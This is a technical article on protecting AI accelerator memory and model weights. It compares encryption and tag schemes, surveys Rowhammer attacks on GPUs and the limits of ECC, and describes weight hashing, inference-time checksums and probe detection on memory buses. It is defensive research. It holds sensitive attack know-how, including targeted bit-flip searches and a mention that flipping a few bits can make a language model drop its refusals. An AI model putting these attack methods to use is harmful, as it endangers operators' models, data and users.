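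The weights keep one version number throughout inference, which stops an attacker from restoring part of a previous model. During training, this number increases with every update, so weights from the previous step have the wrong version. A single version number works only if each update rewrites all the weights, so a fine-tuning run that leaves some layers frozen would need a separate one for those layers. Training also produces gradients, which determine how to adjust the weights. Gradients can share version numbers with activations because the two are stored at different addresses.

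### Larger blocks

Without a tree, the remaining overhead comes from the tags. Accelerators usually move data in pieces much larger than 64 bytes, so one tag can cover more. For $W$ bytes of weights and one 8-byte tag per block of $b$ bytes, the tags take up $8W/b$ bytes. In the 70-billion-weight example, a decode step takes about 3.6 milliseconds without tags:

| Data covered by one tag | Tags for 70 GB | Extra time per token at 19.2 TB/s |
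|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 8.75 GB | 0.46 ms |
| 512 bytes | 1.09 GB | 0.06 ms |
| 1 KB | 547 MB | 0.03 ms |
| 4 KB | 137 MB | 0.007 ms |
| One of 80 layers (875 MB) | 640 bytes | None, if the tags stay on the chip |

Larger blocks make small reads and writes less efficient. The chip has to read all of a 4 KB block to check any part of it, and to change a few bytes it normally has to read the rest of the block and compute a new tag.

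Checking a whole layer at once also finishes later than checking a 4 KB block. A block takes about 55 nanoseconds to arrive over one of Rubin's 256 memory channels, and the chip can hold it in a buffer until it has checked the tag. A whole layer takes 46 microseconds to arrive over all the channels together. At 875 MB, it is far too big to buffer, so the chip has to start computing with weights it hasn't verified.

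Layer tags also locate faults less precisely. A failed tag narrows the fault down only to an 875 MB layer, so the operator has to reload the whole layer or compare it with a clean copy. The operator also has more trouble telling one faulty memory cell from a deliberate change to many weights.

### Five designs

*MGX* and *GuardNN* both come from a group at Cornell University. In *MGX*, the accelerator works out every version number itself. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) is designed to let ordinary software on the host, the server's main processor, schedule the work without having to be trusted. Its accelerator counts inputs, weight updates and activation writes, but when it reads activations back, the host supplies the number of the write that produced them.

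A wrong number from the host can't expose secrets, because the accelerator uses it only to decrypt, but it could defeat the freshness check. An attacker who controlled both the host and the bus could supply the number of an old write along with the old data and tag, and they would match. GuardNN's accelerator therefore hashes all the instructions it receives, including these numbers, and signs the hash together with the output. A user who knows the correct sequence of instructions can then detect the substitution, but only after the computation has finished.

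*TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, is designed for a different kind of chip, the processor of a phone or car. Such a processor often contains a neural processing unit (NPU), a small accelerator that shares external memory with the main processor cores. Trusted software on those cores keeps a table of version numbers, one for each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's output). The NPU's own memory is often too small for a whole tensor, so the NPU works on pieces called tiles. While a layer is running, the table has a version number for each tile. Once the NPU has updated every tile the same number of times, the software merges their entries into one.

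TNPU's table of version numbers took up at most 7.5 KB in the paper's analysis. The table sits in a 128 MB region of external memory protected by a conventional integrity tree, so TNPU still needs a tree, but a smaller one. TNPU puts the version number only into the tag and encrypts with AES-XTS. It would detect a replay, but someone with a passive interposer would still see repeated ciphertext, which is the weakness that WireTap and TEE.fail exploited.

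Shrivastava and Sarangi, in *Securator*, replaced the table with a formula. They found that the version numbers a chip uses within a layer nearly always follow the pattern

$$(1^{\eta}, 2^{\eta}, \ldots, \kappa^{\eta})^{\rho}$$

where an exponent means repetition. Suppose a layer has two input channels and three output tiles, and the chip has room for one output tile at a time. It processes the first channel and writes three partial results with version 1. It then reads them back, adds the second channel's contribution and writes them again with version 2. The sequence is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, so $\eta = 3$ and $\kappa = 2$, and the chip repeats it $\rho$ times, once for each region of the image. A small circuit can generate all the version numbers from three parameters per layer.

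Securator also checks a whole layer at once. The chip computes a 32-byte tag for every 64-byte block but doesn't store it. Instead, it combines the tags by exclusive or into running totals: $M_W$ for blocks it writes, $M_R$ for partial results it reads back, and $M_F$ for finished results when the next layer first reads them. In the example, the chip reads the version 1 tiles back within the layer and the version 2 tiles in the next one. Each written tile therefore appears once on each side of

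$$M_W = M_R \oplus M_F$$

An altered or outdated block changes only the right-hand side of the equation. The equation holds only if the next layer reads everything, which Shrivastava and Sarangi consider reasonable because computing unused results would be pointless. Their method lets the next layer read the blocks in any order. They criticize GuardNN because its 512-byte blocks require the next layer to read data in the order the previous layer wrote it, which they found impractical for modern image networks.

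Combining a layer's tags with exclusive or can also create a weakness, because the result is the same in any order. If each tag covered only its block's ciphertext, an attacker could swap two blocks in a layer without changing the result. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by including the address, version number, layer and position in each tag. Securator's tags already cover the layer, version and position, so this attack doesn't work against Securator as published.

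SeDA treats the problem of storing version numbers as solved by *MGX* and TNPU, and concentrates on the tags. It can check a block, a layer or all the model's weights together. One tag for the whole model easily fits on the chip, but the check finishes only at the end of inference, which for a dense language model means once per token. If the check fails, a server that has held back the token can discard it and its new KV cache entries.

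SeDA's method of saving encryption hardware looks unsafe. It computes one pad for each block, then combines it with AES's internal round keys to get a different pad for each 16-byte piece. The pads therefore differ by the same amounts in every block, and an attacker who knows the contents of one block can calculate them. In 128-bit AES, the difference between two consecutive round keys is enough to recover the main key. The tags use a separate key, so they should still reveal changes.

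*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier scheme to handle layers that divide the same data differently. If one layer writes tiles 12 columns wide and the next reads tiles 8 columns wide, totals computed over tiles don't match, and the chip raises a false alarm. The extension derives the block size from a greatest common divisor, which in this example would be four columns and fit both layouts. It also adds a tag for each tile, between the block and layer levels.

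### What the tests measured

Each result in the table compares a design with the baseline named in its row. Percentages in different rows are not comparable because the simulated chips, memories and networks differ.

| Design | Tags | Trusted | Hardware | Workloads | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN | One per 512 bytes | Accelerator | FPGA for encryption only; simulated accelerator for encryption and tags | Four image networks on the FPGA; nine networks in simulation, including the language model BERT | At most 3.1% on the FPGA and probably about 5% in simulation, against no protection |
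| MGX | 8 bytes per 1 KB | Accelerator | Simulated accelerator with DDR3 | Four image networks | Under 1%, against no protection |
| TNPU | 8 bytes per 64 bytes | Main processor, NPU and protected software | Two simulated NPUs | 14 networks | 10.0% and 7.5% faster than a tree, which was 21.1% and 17.3% slower than no protection |
| Securator | 32-byte totals for each layer | Accelerator, host software and the link between them | Simulated NPU; FPGA demonstration without an alarm | Five image networks, an image generator and a basic transformer | 20.56% faster than its own simulation of TNPU |
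| SeDA | By block, layer or model | Accelerator | Simulated server and edge NPUs | 13 networks, including a transformer | Under 1%, against no protection |
| 2026 extension | As SeDA, plus tiles | Accelerator | As SeDA | As SeDA | Negligible slowdown; under 1.6% more energy for memory access |

GuardNN reports an average simulated overhead of 1.05%, but this was probably meant as 1.05 times the unprotected running time, which is an overhead of 5%. The text also gives an overhead of 5% for one image network, and the paper's comparison table lists that result as 1.05 times the unprotected running time.

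Measured performance depends heavily on the test conditions. In Shrivastava and Sarangi's simulation, GuardNN caused a performance loss of nearly 64%, mainly because they gave it a tag for every 64 bytes and no cache for tags. Hua and colleagues had proposed 512-byte blocks.

Xuan and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by also running other designs on SeDA's simulated server chip. An SGX-style tree with 64-byte blocks slowed the chip by 22.04%. *MGX*'s method, which drops the tree, reduced the slowdown to 10.93% with the same block size and to 4.28% with 512-byte blocks.

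The evidence for training is weaker. The accelerator in the *MGX* simulation could only run inference, so the researchers approximated the backward pass and left out the weight updates, which are the reason for having an update counter.

All these tests used much slower memory than a current accelerator has. SeDA's server chip had a bandwidth of 20 GB/s, about a thousandth of Rubin's. The tags' share of the traffic should carry over to faster memory, but the chip would need far more encryption circuits to keep up. The 2026 extension lists 165 picojoules for a fast AES circuit to process 16 bytes. At 19.2 TB/s, that means 1.2 trillion operations per second and about 200 watts. Newer manufacturing processes would reduce the power, though probably not to the negligible amounts reported for small chips.

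### When the schedule depends on the text

Language models depart from a fixed schedule in several ways. *MGX* points out that irregular reads don't affect version numbers, because only writes change them. Mixture-of-experts routing is therefore not a problem, since all the weights have the same version number.

Routing does complicate layer and model tags, because a chip that reads only a few of a layer's 256 experts can't recompute a tag that covers all of them. The obvious solution is to give each expert its own tag. With 80 such layers, the chip would need 20,480 tags, or 164 KB at eight bytes each, which would still fit on the chip. The number of tokens sent to each expert also varies, so the chip may leave part of an output buffer unwritten. *MGX* allows this as long as nothing reads the unwritten part later.

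*MGX* tested a similar case in software, using image networks that skip calculations a particular input doesn't need. With one storage format, the number of accesses to activations ranged from 1.94 to 2.24 million per image. The version numbers still worked because they depended only on the input and the layer. However, sparse access makes large blocks inefficient. If a language model attends to only a few earlier tokens, it may need a single 128-byte key from a 4 KB block, but checking the tag requires reading the whole block, which is 32 times as much data.

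A paged KV cache is harder to accommodate. Serving software such as vLLM divides the cache into pages and assigns them to conversations as needed. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes a memory manager that can freely schedule, copy, swap and share these physical blocks. The layer and step no longer determine when the chip last wrote to a page, so the chip needs a stored version number for each page, as in TNPU's table. The table need not be large. A hundred users with 8,000 tokens each would fill 50,000 pages of 16 tokens, and at eight bytes per page the table would take up 400 KB.

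Pages also fill up gradually. In the 70-billion-weight example, the keys for one token take up 1,024 bytes in each layer, so a 4 KB block holds four tokens' keys. The chip computes a new tag each time it adds a token's keys. If the page kept the same version number throughout, an attacker could save a half-full block and later restore it with its old tag, which would still be valid. Including the number of tokens in the version would prevent this. The tags also cover the page's address, so when a page is moved, the copy has to go through the chip, which can check the old tags and compute new ones.

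Several conversations can read the same page, so serving many users at once doesn't by itself require more version numbers, but this sharing makes a corrupted page more damaging. vLLM keeps finished pages so that later requests with the same opening text can reuse them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a software check in which the server stores a hash of each finished page and recomputes it whenever a new request reuses the page. If the hashes differ, the server discards the page and rebuilds it from the text.

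This would catch a bit flip between two requests, but not one during a conversation. The server also computes the first hash after the model has finished running, so it would accept a page corrupted before then. An attacker on the memory bus could return the right data for the hash and altered data afterwards.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) presents VeilKV, which encrypts stored KV caches and ties their tags to the owner, the request and the key version. Users can still share a public opening text. In tests, including inside vLLM, VeilKV enforced its checks against altered ciphertext, changed ownership details and shortened files. It checks a stored cache before restoring it, and the model then works from the restored pages. Neither scheme replaces a hardware check on every read, but operators can add either to existing servers.

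### Computing before the check is complete

With a layer or model tag, the accelerator computes with data before verifying it. For a dense model, this does little harm if the server holds back the output until the check passes, because the accelerator makes the same memory accesses regardless of the data's values.

A mixture-of-experts model leaks more information, because altering an activation can change which experts the chip reads next, and an attacker watching the memory addresses would see this before the check failed. Under counter-mode encryption, the attacker can flip chosen bits and might learn something about the secret activation from each attempt. Securator reboots the system after a failed check, which would slow repeated attempts. It would be better to verify activations before use, with a tag for every 64 bytes, and keep the large blocks for weights. Activations take only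 kilobytes per decode step, so the extra tags would hardly affect speed.

Neither the papers on the five designs nor SeDA's extension reports a test on a large language model. The closest is GuardNN's simulation of BERT, which has at most a few hundred million weights. In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten language models with 1.1 to 9 billion weights, using a tag for every 512 bytes. Their design was 13.3% slower than an unprotected chip. On the same simulated chip, a design based on TNPU was 70.9% slower, and one based on TensorTEE, which manages tags for whole tensors, was 38.0% slower. The comparison puts TNPU at a disadvantage because it was designed for an NPU on the same die as the main processor. SecNPU's accelerator is a separate device, so under TNPU's scheme it would have to contact the main processor over an external link for every check.

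SecNPU is also only indirect evidence for schedule-derived version numbers, because it uses stored counters with a 32 KB on-chip cache. The paper doesn't explain what stops an attacker from replaying counters that no longer fit in the cache. To start faster, SecNPU transfers the tags during prefill and checks them afterwards. The first token therefore comes from unverified data, and a server would have to wait for the check before sending it to ensure that tampering hadn't affected it.

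## Bit flips in GPU memory, error correction and checks on weights

An attacker can corrupt a model without physical access to the memory bus, by running an ordinary program on the same GPU. The program uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in a DRAM row by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows. A GPU's usual defence is an error-correcting code, which engineers designed to handle accidental bit flips.

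### How one row disturbs another

Each activation of a memory row makes a little charge leak from cells in neighbouring rows. The next refresh restores the charge, so a bit flips only if enough activations happen within one refresh window. The number needed has fallen over successive generations of memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports thresholds of about 139,000 activations for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured a threshold of 12,300 on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. One memory bank on that card can be activated roughly 500,000 times in a refresh window, about 40 times the threshold.

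DRAM makers responded with target row refresh, in which the memory chip tracks rows that the controller activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways around it. Under a newer scheme, refresh management, the controller counts the activations in each bank and gives the chip extra time for refreshing when the count gets high. JEDEC's standards for DDR5, HBM3 and GDDR6 include this scheme, but *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites work showing that the memory controllers of server and desktop processors with DDR5 don't use it. If these mechanisms fail, only a check on the data can reveal the damage.

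### One, two, three and four flips

Workstation GPUs with GDDR6 offer a code that corrects one flipped bit and detects two, known as SECDED. A small version with four data bits and four check bits shows how it behaves. Number the first seven positions from 1 to 7, and put the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The encoder sets the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that the exclusive or of the numbers of all positions containing a 1 is zero. An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. When the controller reads the block, it computes both values again:

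| Flipped positions | Exclusive or | Number of 1s | Diagnosis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Even | No error | Correct data |
| 5 | 5 | Odd | One flip, at position 5 | Correct data after repair |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | Even | Two flips, positions unknown | Alarm |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 1 | Odd | One flip, at position 1 | The repair adds a fourth wrong bit |
| 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 0 | Even | No error | Wrong data, no alarm |

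Three flips are worse than two because the controller records a successful correction and passes on the damaged data. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

The last row of the table shows why such a code can't authenticate data. Flipping positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 turns any valid block into another valid block. Unlike a MAC, the code has no secret key, so anyone who knows the rule can find such patterns. An attacker on the bus can compute the right check bits for a forged block, and the controller computes them for anything malicious software writes. An old block also passes the check if an attacker restores it with its old check bits.

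NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but this secrecy gives weaker protection than a secret key would. In their work on GPUThor, Lin and colleagues inferred part of the design from error reports and the running times of their own programs. They concluded that each 32 bytes of data have two bytes of check bits, one for each half. But a true SECDED code needs nine check bits for 128 bits of data. With only eight, the controller would have to treat some double flips as single ones. Either the protection is slightly weaker than its name suggests, or the layout differs a little from the one they inferred.

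### From eight flips to 377,000 per gigabyte

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate GPU rather than one built into a processor. Lin and colleagues tested four of the A6000's memory banks for about 30 hours each, with ECC off, and found eight bit flips. They assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on a shared GPU, as some cloud services allow, and that the attacker can influence where the victim's data is placed in memory.

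A single bit flip was enough to ruin the accuracy of five image classifiers, which stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number with a five-bit exponent. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. Two of the four flips tested hit this bit and reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to under 0.5% in all five models. The other two hit the mantissa, which stores the number's fractional digits, and had almost no effect. Each attempt flipped a bit in a different weight, and with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

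Three papers in 2026 instead described attacks on the GPU's page tables, which the GPU keeps in the same memory as the data. A bit flip in the right entry can give a program control of its own page table, which lets it read and write all the GPU's memory. The program may also reach the host's memory, unless an IOMMU (a circuit that restricts which host addresses a device can use) blocks it.

| Attack | Reported flips | Main result |
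|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 8 in four banks of an A6000 | Classifiers reduced to guessing |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 129 per bank on an A6000 | Control of GPU memory, and of host memory with the IOMMU off |
| GeForge (2026) | 1,171 on an RTX 3060, 202 on an A6000 | As GDDRHammer |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 5.6 per bank on an A6000 | Control of GPU memory, and of the host even with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor (2026) | 72,768 to 377,552 per gigabyte on four card models | Control of the host with ECC on, shown on an A6000 |

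The GeForge counts come from Tom's Hardware. Counts from different papers are hard to compare because researchers test different amounts of memory in different ways. The GPUThor paper, for instance, lists GDDRHammer at 94.8 flips per bank.

Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs for *GDDRHammer* and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable, so the card used in *GPUHammer* was not unusual. *GeForge* showed the same problem on a popular desktop card, although Wan, Guo and colleagues confirm in their *GeForge* slides that the attack can access host memory only if the IOMMU is off.

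*GPUBreach* matters most for checks on weights because it shows that an attacker can ruin a model's accuracy without changing its weights. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used their control of GPU memory to change a single branch instruction in the copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, that was loaded there. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero for models that used the library. They also used that control to copy a language model's weights, so a bit-flip attack can lead to theft of weights as well as corruption.

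### Why ECC held until 2026

Enabling ECC stopped the first four attacks because their flips were too sparse for two to land in the same protected block. Suppose $n$ flips fall at random among $N$ blocks of 16 bytes. The expected numbers of blocks with two and three flips are roughly

$$E_2 \approx \frac{n^2}{2N}, \qquad E_3 \approx \frac{n^3}{6N^2}$$

GPUHammer found two flips per bank, and an A6000 bank has about 8.4 million blocks, so the expected number of double flips per bank was about one in four million. GPUThor found 23,597 flips per bank on the A5000, where a bank has about 4.2 million blocks. For the four banks tested, the formula predicts 265 double flips (66 per bank) and 0.5 triple flips. Lin and colleagues counted 306 double flips and 2 triple flips. Across all four cards, they found 387 double flips, compared with about 335 predicted.

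Random placement therefore explains most of the multiple flips, and the attackers didn't need a special method to defeat the code. It also means that protection weakens quickly as flips increase, since ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double flips and a thousand times as many triple ones. Even if ECC has stopped weak attacks, an operator can't assume it will stop a stronger one.

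### GPUThor with ECC switched on

The 387 double and 2 triple flips came from tests with ECC off, though The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* presents them as results with ECC on. The researchers could enable ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud company they rented the other cards from didn't allow it. In four of that card's 384 banks, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one silent corruption. A search of all the banks might find around a hundred silent corruptions, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single event.

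After an A6000 GPU detects an uncorrectable error, running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds and can spread the damage by using the corrupted data. The error-correction circuit still tries to repair the data, which often makes the corruption worse. The affected blocks had between 2 and 13 wrong bits, about 5 on average.

In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on a Rubin GPU, a decode step takes 3.6 milliseconds, so a ten-millisecond delay would cover nearly three tokens. An inference server could hold each token for slightly longer than the delay and discard it if an error report arrives. This wouldn't contain an attacker who has used the delay to take over the host. In the experiment, taking over the host took less than a millisecond with the IOMMU off.

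The silent corruption was more powerful, since the program kept running and Lin and colleagues gained full control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. They spent about four days locating usable bits, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes.

ECC also gives an attacker a way to shut the GPU down. Each uncorrectable error on these cards kills every running program and requires a reset. The researchers estimate that about one error per hour would cause 5.5 hours of downtime a day on a cloud machine. The GPU also replaces the affected row with a spare after each error. A bank has eight spares, and the ninth error makes the card eligible for warranty replacement. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

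ECC detects tampering better than the successful attack suggests. Someone hammering blindly would have caused dozens of crashes for each silent corruption. The four-day preparation avoids those crashes by finding single flips, but the GPU corrects and counts these. A sudden rise in corrected errors is therefore a good early warning. The operator has to act on it quickly, since the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing. A failing chip could cause the same rise, but it would rarely do so only while a particular customer's program is running.

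### NVIDIA's advice

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by urging customers to enable system-level ECC, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. That was sound advice at the time, but on the A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in GPUHammer's tests. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out cards with ECC off by default.

NVIDIA issued a second notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for researchers, the company now recommends ECC with an active IOMMU and says ECC alone is not a complete defence. It also advises customers to watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and retired rows, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update can't fully solve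 the problem.

NVIDIA says in its notice that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host, but the researchers disagree. NVIDIA's claim is true of the attack that used detected errors but not of the one that used silent corruption. Turning on the IOMMU is still worthwhile because the attacker then has to rely on silent corruption, which is much rarer.

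### What the tests on HBM show

Data-centre accelerators mostly use HBM, and the evidence on bit flips in it is incomplete. HBM cells can disturb each other, and GPUHammer cites laboratory tests on HBM2 chips with a bit-flip threshold of around 20,000 activations. At about 45 nanoseconds between activations, a bank has time for some 700,000 in a 32-millisecond refresh window, far more than that threshold. But in such tests a programmable board controls the memory directly, while an attacker on a working accelerator has to go through its caches, its memory controller and the memory's own defences.

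Nobody had publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a deployed HBM accelerator by August 2026. GPUHammer produced no flips in four banks of an A100 with HBM2e. GPUThor's stronger method produced none on an A30 with HBM2, but the researchers tested only 1 GB of its memory. GPUThor also failed on GDDR6X cards and newer GDDR6 cards, so the type of memory may matter less than the defences in each generation. GPUHammer had also failed on a GDDR6 laptop card. These results apply only to the methods tested, and the flip count on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in a year on the same hardware.

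Newer HBM also has on-die ECC, which corrects errors before data leaves the memory stack. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature enable it automatically. An attacker then needs several flips in one block to have any effect. The GPUThor paper notes that researchers have already achieved this on DDR5 with on-die ECC. If the stack doesn't report the errors it corrects, the operator gets no early warning from them and may learn of an attack only when it starts to succeed.

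The GPUThor paper argues that the A100's error-correcting code would still miscorrect triple bit flips, although the card can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. An attacker would first have to produce those flips, which no one has shown on an A100. Some reports go further than the paper and suggest that GPUThor's takeover could work on the card.

The way a GPU is shared also affects the risk. Some NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can be split into partitions with separate memory channels, and NVIDIA's confidential computing assigns whole GPUs to one customer. Lin and colleagues point out that both arrangements keep two customers' data out of the same memory bank, which stops one customer from flipping bits in the other's data by hammering. Neither arrangement separates the weights from untrusted code that the customer runs, such as a package that came with a downloaded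 model.

### Choosing which weights to change

A check on the weights has to deal with more than random flips. An attacker who knows the model can estimate how much each possible flip would increase its error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,\Delta w$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change that the flip makes to weight $w$. The attacker picks the most damaging bit, recalculates and repeats. Rakin, He and Fan used this kind of search in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million bits of weights. Thirteen flips reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while a hundred random flips reduced it by less than one percentage point. *PrisonBreak* (2025) applies targeted flips to language models, and at most 25 are enough to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

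Rowhammer limits which bits an attacker can flip, because only some cells are vulnerable and each tends to flip in one direction. Even under GPUThor, only about one bit in 75,000 on the A6000 flipped. Hitting 13 particular bits would require a lot of luck or control over where the model is placed in memory. However, an attacker who takes over the page tables can write any value to any weight without further flips.

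### Hashing the weights

The most thorough software check compares a cryptographic hash of the weights with one from the developer. A standard 256-bit hash has a negligible chance of missing any change, whether to one bit or to the whole model. Many systems hash a model when they load it. Hashing 70 GB takes 35 seconds at 2 GB per second, a plausible speed for one processor core. An ordinary hash processes a file in sequence, so a faster system splits the file into pieces, hashes them in parallel and then hashes the list of results.

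Spoczynski and Melara, in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), propose running the integrity check on the GPU. This is faster for large models and can cover the copy of the weights in GPU memory that the model will use. One pass takes at least as long as a decode step, plus the time for the hash arithmetic.

A hash computed when a model loads can't detect later changes to the weights, and a server may keep the model in memory for weeks. Repeating the hash at intervals can detect these changes. If each pass takes half a second, one pass per minute uses less than 1% of the GPU's time. At 270 tokens per second, a change made just after a pass could still affect about 16,000 tokens before the next pass detects it.

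Checking the weights' hash works well against Rowhammer alone, because the damage to a weight lasts. It works less well if an attacker can write to GPU memory, because they could restore the original weights before each check. They could also alter the program that computes the hash. Keeping the reference hash on the host and sending the GPU a new random number to include in each hash would stop the altered program from repeating an old answer. But a GPU with 288 GB of memory has room for a clean 70 GB copy of the weights, which the altered program could hash instead. An attacker could also change cuBLAS, as GPUBreach did, without affecting the weights' hash.

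### Checksums during inference

RADAR, which Li, Rakin and colleagues published in 2021, closes the gap between passes by checking weights as the processor uses them. It was an early defence against targeted flips, for networks with 8-bit integer weights. It divides each layer into groups of weights drawn from different parts of the layer, adds up each group and keeps only two bits of the sum $M$:

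$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{128} \right\rfloor \bmod 4$$

A flip in the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, which always changes $s$. For example, if the flip raises $M$ from 1,000 to 1,128, $s$ changes from 3 to 0. The processor then sets every weight in the group to zero, which usually harms a network much less than one huge wrong weight.

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 targeted flips and restored accuracy from below 1% to above 69%. It added less than 1% to inference time in simulation. With 512 weights in each group, the reference values take up less than 6 KB for ResNet-18 and would take up about 34 MB for a model with 70 billion weights. They have to be stored somewhere the attacker can't write, which is much easier to arrange for 6 KB than for 34 MB.

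An informed attacker has several ways around a two-bit checksum. A flip worth 64 changes $s$ only about half the time, and smaller flips rarely do, so the attacker can flip more of the less significant bits instead. Two top-bit flips in opposite directions cancel out. RADAR makes such pairs harder to find by using a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. If an attacker replaced a whole group with random values, one in four replacements would pass. The design also depends on integer weights, because in a floating-point model the damaging bit is in the exponent and a sum would need a different rule.

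Few trained weights are anywhere near 3,277, so software could catch both of GPUHammer's damaging flips with a simple range check that looks for values larger than any in the original model, though an attacker who knew the limit would keep the altered weights below it.

### Checking behaviour and code

BitShield, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), protects models that a compiler has turned into stand-alone programs, where an attacker can flip bits in the instructions as well as the weights. The compiler adds checks that the network still behaves as it should, and mixes checksums of the code into the network's calculations. Disabling a checksum therefore disturbs the model's output, which makes the defence harder to remove than a separate program that periodically scans memory.

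In tests against attackers who knew the design, BitShield stopped an average of 97.51% of attacks and slowed the models by 2.47%. The checks run with the model, so attackers can't exploit a gap between scans. They may still be able to keep trying, and if attempts were independent, 28 of them would give about an even chance of at least one success. The operator should therefore remove the suspect program from the machine at the first alarm, not just reload the model.

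A behavioural check also needs some tolerance, or it would raise false alarms on unusual inputs. An attacker can aim for changes within that tolerance, such as an error on one rare input. Hashes don't have this weakness. On a GPU, a defence like BitShield would also have to cover shared libraries such as cuBLAS, which the model's owner usually doesn't compile.

### Activations have nothing to compare with

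These hashes and checksums don't work for activations, because no one knows the correct values in advance. Software can instead compute a checksum when one kernel writes its results and verify it when the next kernel reads them, which would catch most bit flips in between. But an attacker with write access could change the checksum along with the data. Software can also check that activations fall within a plausible range, but this catches only extreme values.

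During decode, activations take only kilobytes, so a server could store two copies in different banks and compare them before use. A Rowhammer attacker would then have to flip the same bit in both copies during the short time before the next kernel reads them. The second copy adds almost nothing to memory traffic, since the weights still cross the bus only once. But it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the page tables, because they can write the same wrong value to both copies.

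## Sensing a probe on the wires

A probe has to draw a little energy from a signal to read it, which changes the wire's electrical properties. A sensor may detect this change, even though passive readout leaves no trace in the data.

### Impedance and reflection

A signal on a circuit board travels at about 15 cm per nanosecond. While it is under way, the ratio of its voltage to its current depends on the wire's shape and the material around it. This ratio is the characteristic impedance, $Z_0$, often about 50 ohms. If the impedance is the same all along the wire and at the far end, nothing reflects. Where it changes from $Z_0$ to $Z$, part of the signal travels back towards the sender. The reflected fraction is

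$$\Gamma = \frac{Z - Z_0}{Z + Z_0}$$

A probe with resistance $R$ gives the signal a second path, parallel to the rest of the wire, so $Z = RZ_0/(R+Z_0)$. Substituting this gives

$$\Gamma = -\frac{Z_0}{2R + Z_0}$$

For a 1,000-ohm probe on a 50-ohm wire, $\Gamma$ is −50/2,050, or about −2.4%. The minus sign means the echo is inverted. The memory still receives 97.6% of the voltage, which is normally enough to read every bit correctly.

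The echo's timing shows where the probe is. The signal travels to the probe and back, as *RF Measurement Techniques* (2020) explains, so an echo that returns after one nanosecond comes from 7.5 cm away. This method is called time-domain reflectometry. According to *T-TER* (2019), a paper on protecting wires inside chips, engineers first developed it to find faults in long telephone and optical lines.

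### DIVOT

No real wire is perfectly uniform. Small variations in its shape and materials produce a pattern of faint echoes that differs from wire to wire and that a manufacturer can't reproduce on purpose. Xu, Mauldin and colleagues (2020), in *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base*, use this pattern as a fingerprint. Their design, DIVOT, works in four steps:

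1. **Enrolment.** At the factory or during installation, a circuit at each end of the memory bus measures the wire's pattern and stores it.
2. **Measurement.** While the machine runs, both circuits keep measuring the pattern. The edges of ordinary signals serve as test pulses, so traffic doesn't have to stop. The clock wire is the easiest to use because its edges are so regular.
3. **Comparison.** Each circuit compares the new pattern with the stored one. Their overall similarity shows whether this is still the same wire, and the squared difference at each point shows where it has changed.
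4. **Response.** If the patterns don't match, the processor stops using the memory, and the memory module refuses reads and writes.

The stored pattern has to be protected from overwriting, or an attacker could replace it with one measured with the probe in place. It doesn't have to be secret, because knowing the pattern doesn't help an attacker build a wire that matches it.

The echoes can be weaker than the electrical noise, and a converter precise enough to measure them directly would be too bulky. DIVOT instead uses a comparator, a simple circuit that outputs a 1 if the echo's voltage is above a reference voltage and a 0 if it is below. Noise makes the output vary from one repetition to the next, and the share of 1s, $p$, reveals the voltage:

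$$V = V_{\text{ref}} + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the echo is a tenth of $\sigma$ above the reference, 54% of the outputs are 1s, which is easy to tell from 50% after ten thousand repetitions. The circuit then shifts its sampling time by 11.16 picoseconds and repeats the process, building up the pattern in steps of 0.84 mm along the wire.

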